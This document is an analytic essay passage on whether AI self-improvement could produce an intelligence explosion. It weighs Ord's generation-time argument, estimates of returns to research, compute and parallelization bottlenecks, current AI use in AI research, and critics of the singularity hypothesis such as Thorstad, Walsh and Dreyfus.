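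In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord objects that real self-improvement comes in separate rounds. A company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that A reaches infinity by some finite date.

Let Tₙ be the time the nth round takes and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

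ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

For A to pass every level by a finite date, infinitely many rounds of self-improvement must happen before that date, and their gains must have no finite total. Finitely many rounds can't be enough, because each adds a finite gain and so their total is finite. If both conditions hold, the gains add up past any given level before the date.

If each round of self-improvement takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, but only finitely many fit before any given date. To fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, the length of a round has to shrink towards zero fast enough. No gain per round, however large, can make up for rounds that shorten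 too slowly.

Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second case is singular, becoming infinite after about 100 years. But if both start with A at 1, the first reaches about 10⁶²⁰ after four rounds, or 25 months, when the second has just passed 3. So whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dramatic an intelligence explosion would be over any period people care about.

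Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In the continuous model, this requires an unusual equation, such as dA/dt = A log A. With rounds of fixed length, it happens whenever doubling A more than doubles the gain per round. Ord therefore considers such growth much more likely than singular growth.

### Four phases

A generation time of zero is very unlikely. An AI agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research. Better ways of training a model take months to develop, and a replacement for today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects each kind of round to have some minimum length, and suggests that an explosion might go through four phases:

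1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each round of self-improvement raises the AI's capability by 10%, the first round takes six months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. If this continued forever, capability would become infinite after five years. If no round can take less than a month, the speed-up ends after about 17 rounds, and capability then grows about threefold a year, compared with 1.2-fold at the start. This minimum keeps capability finite but delays a hundredfold gain by less than two years, from just under five years to just under seven. At a constant six months per round, the same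 gain would take more than 24 years.

Early data would be a poor guide to how such a process will continue. If growth rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, an economist who assumes the equation dA/dt = kA^r will conclude that A will become infinite in a finite time. But if the rate keeps rising by ten points each month, A never becomes infinite. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, because faster growth in one period can offset slow growth in another.

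Small measurement errors also matter a great deal near the dividing line. With r = 0.95, A rises from 1 to 2.65 by time 1, and with r = 1.05 it rises to 2.79. No existing measure of AI ability could reliably tell those two values apart. By time 19, A is about 630,000 in the first case and about 10²⁶ in the second.

### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves?

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. In a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this in fields from farming to medicine. Regularly doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

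The same figures can also be read as evidence for an intelligence explosion. Research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in the number of components. People did most of the research, and doubling the number of components on a chip does not double the number of researchers, so chips did not cause an explosion.

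Better AI software could have that effect if AI did the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

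Economists summarise this contest with one number, the *returns to research*, which is how many times the software doubles when total research effort doubles. It is about 0.6 in the slow example and 1.7 in the fast one. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if the returns are above 1. Many papers also call this number r, but it is not the exponent in the growth equation. A common model makes the speed of progress proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of the software, λ is how much extra researchers help, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. The returns are λ/β. If L grows in proportion to A, the exponent is 1 + λ − β. The returns and the exponent are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

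Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI had made from the history of several kinds of software:

| Field | Returns to research |
| --- | --- |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.1 |
| Chess | 0.8 |

The figure for image recognition, which they consider the most relevant, could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. They raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Then they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power, which an explosion driven by software alone would not have. Both adjustments are guesses, and either could move an estimate across the threshold.

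Newer estimates have not removed the uncertainty. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. They also describe serious problems with the data, such as having to measure research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field.

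*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, would imply. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and AI takes over all the research, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if nothing else held it back.

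A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers normally duplicate some of one another's work. Some of the progress counted as researchers' work may have come from growing computing power. If λ and β were both half as large, the returns would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about two years and eight months. Software would also have to improve about 130,000-fold along the way, instead of about 360-fold, which leaves much more opportunity to run into a limit.

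Even returns below 1 could bring rapid progress for a while. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. People living through that year might find it hard to believe that progress was slowing down.

Software is also only one part of the feedback. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled several research sectors that help one another, in an economy whose growth pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Ord's point about generation time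 is a reason not to take the infinity literally, but the simulation shows that weak feedback in several sectors can combine to produce explosive growth.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and hiring more researchers does not increase the supply of chips. How much this limits progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are.

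Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which, under one standard formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as it is today. This limit depends heavily on σ, which is about 0.83 in the example. The table uses the same formula and gives computing power and thinking equal weight.

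| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| Near 0 | None |

A 32-fold speed-up would fit a year of progress into less than two weeks, while a twofold one would hardly count as an explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their main model, thinking easily replaces computing power. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, σ is close to zero. The same data therefore support either an explosion or no acceleration, depending on the model.

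Which of the two models is right depends on whether small experiments are informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests they can be. But Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improves large models much more than small ones. A company that ran only small experiments might have underestimated it.

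With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. This solves the problem if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow along with the largest models, the advantage disappears, because the same software also lets the company train larger models.

### Work that cannot be hurried

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI agent needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research. If AI could match expert researchers using that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten.

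The effect of 20 million researchers is much less clear. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before anyone can build on it. Two teams that make the same discovery also contribute little more than one.

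In standard models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. Trammell instead puts a limit on this speedup that depends on the tools for dividing and combining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, the technological explosion is slower, and if they improve too slowly, AI research raises the growth rate once, after which growth stops accelerating. Historical returns to research can't be used to predict which will happen, because human research teams never grew fast enough to test the limit. Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is likely and proposes measuring the limit directly by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents.

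Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Companies could shorten training by using some of their efficiency gains for speed. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a company with a 30-fold efficiency gain cuts its training time to a third and still increases the effective size of its models tenfold. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one, though nobody knows by how much.

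Tasks that only people can do set another limit. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an intelligence explosion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, but Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will prove hardest.

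Several groups that have weighed these obstacles still consider a large acceleration possible. Epoch AI judged in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) that the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent AI from improving very quickly after it takes over AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden put the chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20%. These are informed guesses from a small group of researchers who share much of the same data. They describe a burst of progress that could transform the field and then slow down.

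### How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI already does a large part of the work at leading companies. Chan and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's figures, that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's code output per person was eight times what it had been before the release of its coding tool, Claude Code.

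OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI just as quickly. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher used almost no paid AI work in February and about $600 worth a day by late August. Most of the rise came after late July, when Willison guesses staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led within weeks to much heavier use of AI in research, which is the first half of the feedback loop.

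The second half is harder to see. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, since some of it may be code that programmers would not have bothered to write themselves. If the 26% of work that AI now does had taken 26% of everyone's time, and now took none, people would get through their work only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger if AI does work that people would never have had time for, or smaller if they spend the time they save checking its work for mistakes. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete.

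In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set a demanding test, *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is met if progress would still speed up after companies stopped adding staff and chips. Chan and colleagues conclude from that work that productivity gains have not yet reached the level this test requires, but that newer systems are probably getting close. In a note for METR (2026), two economists from the Cunningham team say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but find overwhelming evidence for none of them and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

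METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but staff and computing power were growing too, so the estimate does not settle whether self-improvement can keep going. A company could learn more by holding both constant for one group of researchers and measuring whether each new model sped up that group's progress.

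## Is the belief in a singularity a weak induction or wishful extrapolation?

No experiment has isolated self-improvement, so people who expect an intelligence explosion have to argue from general principles or past trends. Critics reply that the principles rest on too little evidence, that the trends will not last, or that believers want a singularity to happen.

### Two kinds of induction

Chalmers writes that his conclusion follows from his premises by logic and mathematical induction, which is a method of proof. If the first domino in a row falls, and every falling domino knocks over the next, then they all fall, however long the row is. The proof is as certain as arithmetic, but it doesn't establish that the dominoes in a particular row are close enough together. Someone has to determine that by empirical induction, which means examining some of the dominoes and drawing a conclusion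 about the rest that could be wrong.

Good's argument depends heavily on its empirical part, as a parody that Chalmers heard from a teacher at Berkeley shows. If people trained a "superteacher" who was better than every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains can only learn so much. Chalmers notes that a defender of the original argument can reply that designing AI is different, which may well be true but needs evidence.

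### The Turing example

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the gap in their design abilities relatively small, yet it led to the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance".

Thorstad has two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from a single moment near the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that a small gain in ability once had a large result and still doubt that this will happen dozens of times in a row. Second, the example is about design ability, which is not the same as intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Even if the argument is only about design ability, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Turing may also have been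 far better at design than the average person, not just slightly better.

Both objections are sound. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only a few dozen generations, but one example, chosen for its success, is too little evidence even for that. In Germany, Konrad Zuse finished a programmable computer in 1941, apparently without knowing of Turing's work, so the state of technology probably mattered as well as the designer's talent. Chalmers, however, claims only "some plausibility" for the thesis.

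### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow as the singularity hypothesis requires. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argues that AI researchers would not solve this problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them. That is right, but progress can still speed up if better AI adds researchers faster than ideas get harder to find.

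He also gives bottlenecks and physical constraints as reasons. The smallest transistors, for example, are only about ten atoms wide. These obstacles are real, but estimates of how much they would slow self-improvement vary enormously.

Thorstad's fourth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

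Some of those gains look linear because of the units, as the chess example showed. Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure that had improved exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon, published the next year, is a good candidate. The horizon grew 3.3-fold a year at first and tenfold a year more recently. If effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, the horizon grew roughly as the square root of compute in the first period and in proportion to compute in the second. This weakens Thorstad's argument, though hours of human work may not be the right unit for intelligence either.

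His remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. Someone who started at 1% should then put the probability of an explosion at 17%, while someone who started at 10% should put it at 69%, even though they agree about the evidence.

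The starting probability of a singularity should depend on how much growth is claimed. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, argues that economic growth has been accelerating for most of history, so further acceleration would not be extraordinary. But the data on ancient economies are poor, and growth has slowed since about 1975. Thorstad is more convincing when he stresses how much the strongest versions of the singularity hypothesis claim. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A low starting probability is reasonable for that, but much less so for a hundredfold gain over several decades.

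Sudden jumps in ability would let AI advance quickly even if growth were otherwise slow. Thorstad addresses this in a footnote, where he accepts that emergent abilities are real but says someone still has to explain why they make superintelligence likely. In the discussion of *Summary*, a defender of the paper adds that appealing to a leap to superintelligence would mean abandoning the original argument, which relies on repeated self-improvement. This is correct, although a jump could still give AI the skills to start improving itself.

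### Answers to the critics

Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries in 2012, too early to address Thorstad. He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, of whom only three discussed his argument in detail. One of them, the philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers answered that superintelligence does not require such a machine, because mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same mathematical class of computer yet differ enormously in intelligence.

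Another sceptic, Igor Aleksander, argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design something more intelligent. Chalmers replied that machine learning or artificial evolution might succeed without that knowledge. AI's record since then supports Chalmers, because developers don't fully understand how the models they have trained work, yet those models outperform people at many tasks.

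The most direct answer to Thorstad is *Rebooting the singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with evidence about machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would explode.

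The discussion below their announcement concerns the model's assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. A critic objected that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would have all of that engineer's blind spots. The reply was that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented candidates. Both effects are plausible, and experiments with groups of AI agents could measure how large they are.

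Thorstad rejects the weak version as a change of subject. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, he says everyone used to agree that a singularity meant accelerating growth to a level orders of magnitude above humans. He says defenders now add the word "weak" to retreat from that claim.

Thorstad is right that an AI slightly more intelligent than people would not be a singularity. But Chalmers's 2010 argument doesn't require the percentage gains to increase. A steady 10% per generation is enough, and Thorstad's paper acknowledges that Chalmers models the explosion as exponential growth. This is an older, more moderate position between the two versions. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that rapid self-improvement is credible.

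### Kurzweil's charts

Ray Kurzweil relies more on trends than on premises. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his predictions that by 2029 AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his past forecasts at 86%, though some independent estimates are much lower.

Kurzweil's best-known charts show the time between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades, which suggests that history is speeding up towards a singularity. To answer the charge that he had picked events to fit this pattern, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

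Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2006 that the acceleration of history may come from the way people remember it, because they give recent periods far more attention than distant ones. All fifteen lists could share this bias. If a historian picks events from about 1,000 years ago, 100 years ago, ten years ago and last year, the gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. But a historian in 1500 who used the same method would have found history speeding up towards 1500.

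The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected several of the lists himself, criticised Kurzweil's work as unscientific. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, he argued that an S-shaped curve fits the milestones better than an exponential, and that the growth of complexity should have peaked around 1990. His forecast has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, since both depend on which events count as milestones.

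Kurzweil's charts of computing power are much better evidence, because anyone can check how many calculations a machine performs per dollar. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees with him that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but finds obvious weaknesses in equating intelligence with processing power.

Bostrom also extrapolated from computing. He imagined that roughly constant effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months, in line with past improvements in chips and software. Each doubling then adds twice as much ability as the last for the same effort. If the system's contribution to the work also grows in proportion to its ability, then ability grows at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite in a finite time. Thorstad objects that progress in chips is not a measure of intelligence and that, as Bloom and colleagues found, the effort behind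 it was far from constant. This is a serious objection to using the history of chips as evidence for Bostrom's model.

### An infinite population in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for world population that fitted estimates going back about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which the paper's title gives as Friday, 13 November 2026. The table compares the formula's values with United Nations estimates, in billions.

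| Year | Formula | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

By 1990, the growth rate already showed that the formula was failing. Growth had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.7%, when the formula required 2.7%. It was also clear that growth had slowed because people in many countries were having fewer children. A believer could still have said that the critics had been wrong for decades, because the real population had been slightly ahead of the forecast for thirty years.

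Thorstad uses this case to argue that a period of accelerating growth is no evidence that the acceleration will last. This is a good warning, although we can't tell from one famous failure how often such forecasts fail. The case is also a reason to watch growth rates as well as totals. By that measure, AI progress has not begun to slow, since the time horizon now doubles in about half the time it used to take.

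### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The encyclopedia entry *technological singularity* cites the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who observe that technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which progress speeds up at first and later levels off. The early part of such a curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and almost exactly double in the first year.

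| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

When an S-curve of this type has reached 3% of its ceiling, it is about 3% below the exponential, which is less than the error in any measure of AI ability. The percentage gap stays about equal to the share of the ceiling reached, so by the time the gap is obvious, the S-curve has already risen a good part of the way to the ceiling.

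We can't infer endless growth from a curve that still looks exponential, or a nearby ceiling from the fact that most technologies eventually reach one. New technologies can also replace old ones. Kurzweil points out that computing kept its pace as it moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. But expecting this pattern to continue is also an induction, and the pattern holds only as long as people keep finding replacements.

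### Walsh and Dreyfus

Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives six arguments against runaway growth. Three are about diminishing returns, limits on intelligence and problems that take too long to compute. The other three are about whether intelligence feeds back on itself at all.

One objection is that speed alone does not make a system more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Chalmers agrees, but a faster researcher can still help bring about an intelligence explosion.

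Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. He says it is circular to assume that people are intelligent enough to start the process. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the human level as magical. But the human level matters because people do AI research, so a machine that matches them at it can be copied into a much larger workforce than any company could hire.

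Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself, and he considers this argument among the strongest. People can learn to do better at a task much more easily than they can learn to learn better. In 2016 he could add that deep learning, the method behind current AI, had got better at recognising speech and images without improving itself. That description is now outdated because AI does a growing share of AI research, although people still direct the work. Walsh's distinction is still useful because doing more research does not necessarily mean making discoveries faster.

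Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, examined all six of Walsh's arguments and came to similar conclusions, but judged a singularity more likely. He and Walsh therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to extrapolating from early success. He used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that any progress, however small, is progress along a continuous path to human-level AI. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon, which the monkey does get closer to but can never reach by climbing.

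Dreyfus's objection was strong when AI programs worked only in tiny artificial worlds. It has become weaker as one family of methods has gone from simple text prediction to proving famous open conjectures. But it still applies to any ability that current methods have not improved, and each further stage needs its own evidence.

### Faith and wishful thinking

In 2012, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the harsher charge that believers in the singularity are *fideists*, people who believe on faith alone. They found neither a convincing proof nor enough empirical evidence for a singularity. They compared belief in it with belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that nobody has seen and that lie far away in time. They allowed that a singularity might still happen.

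Some statements by believers sound religious. Thorstad quotes Kurzweil's promise that technology will make even death "a soluble problem", and a young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". But hope can't explain the belief in general. Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence, though he later became one of the best-known people warning that it could kill everyone. Fear can also distort judgement.

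The charge that belief in a singularity is a matter of faith was more reasonable in 2012 than it is now, because researchers have since estimated returns to research, measured bottlenecks and published probabilities that later evidence can change. Their evidence is incomplete, and claims without such support are still common. A commenter on *Summary* complains about people who casually assert that human-level AI will solve cold fusion in six months.

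Wishful thinking can also show up in forecasts. If people hope that AI will save them from death, they should tend to predict that it will arrive just before they would otherwise die. A 30-year-old might then expect it within 50 years and a 70-year-old within 15. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 with a collection of 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. They compared the dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no sign of the pattern.

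They found instead that more than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever they were made. That is soon enough to be exciting, but too late for anyone to check before the forecaster has moved on. Experts' forecasts resembled those of non-experts and earlier forecasts that had already failed. So the test counts against one form of wishful thinking but gives no reason to trust the dates. It also covered only forecasts of human-level AI, not of an intelligence explosion.

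Longevity is only one possible motive. Companies can attract investors by predicting enormous progress, and predictions of enormous danger can help safety organisations raise donations. Sceptics have aims too. In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad says he wants more time and money to go to pressing global problems that affect people today, and he worries that the singularity argument diverts donations from them. These motives don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to check everyone's forecasts in the same way.

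### Failed forecasts on both sides

Believers have a poor record of predicting dates. The first three forecasts in the table come from believers, the next from Kurzweil, and the last two from sceptics.

| Forecast | Year made | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | 1965 | Wrong |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | 1993 | Late, though he allowed until 2030 |
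| Yudkowsky: a singularity by 2021 | 1996 | Wrong, and he later disowned it |
| Kurzweil: AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 | 2005 | Open |
| Walsh: superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years | 2016 | Open |
| Gary Marcus: deep learning "is hitting a wall" | 2022 | Wrong about progress overall |

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published his essay eight months before ChatGPT came out. He was partly right about reliability, since the best models still make mistakes that people would avoid, but deep learning then improved enormously. In late 2024, several news outlets reported disappointing gains from larger models. That may have been true of the older training method, but companies turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and progress sped up.

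Laplace's rule, the method for predicting coin flips, gives a rough estimate of how much these failures should raise confidence that growth will continue. Suppose ten rounds of AI improvement have succeeded, and we know nothing else about what makes a round succeed. The rule gives a 92% chance that the next round will succeed too, but only an 18% chance that the next 49 all will. The record is therefore much better evidence for a little more growth than for a lot more.

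AI has passed the levels at which some sceptics expected it to stall. Any ceiling must therefore be higher, but their failed predictions do not show how much higher. Most past growth also came from more money, chips and people, whereas an intelligence explosion requires AI's own contribution to become the main source of growth.

Knowing the cause of a trend can justify a much longer forecast than the trend alone. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they understand the orbits. AI researchers have no comparable understanding of AI progress. Some of their best estimates of the returns to research imply that progress would speed up, and others imply that it would slow down.
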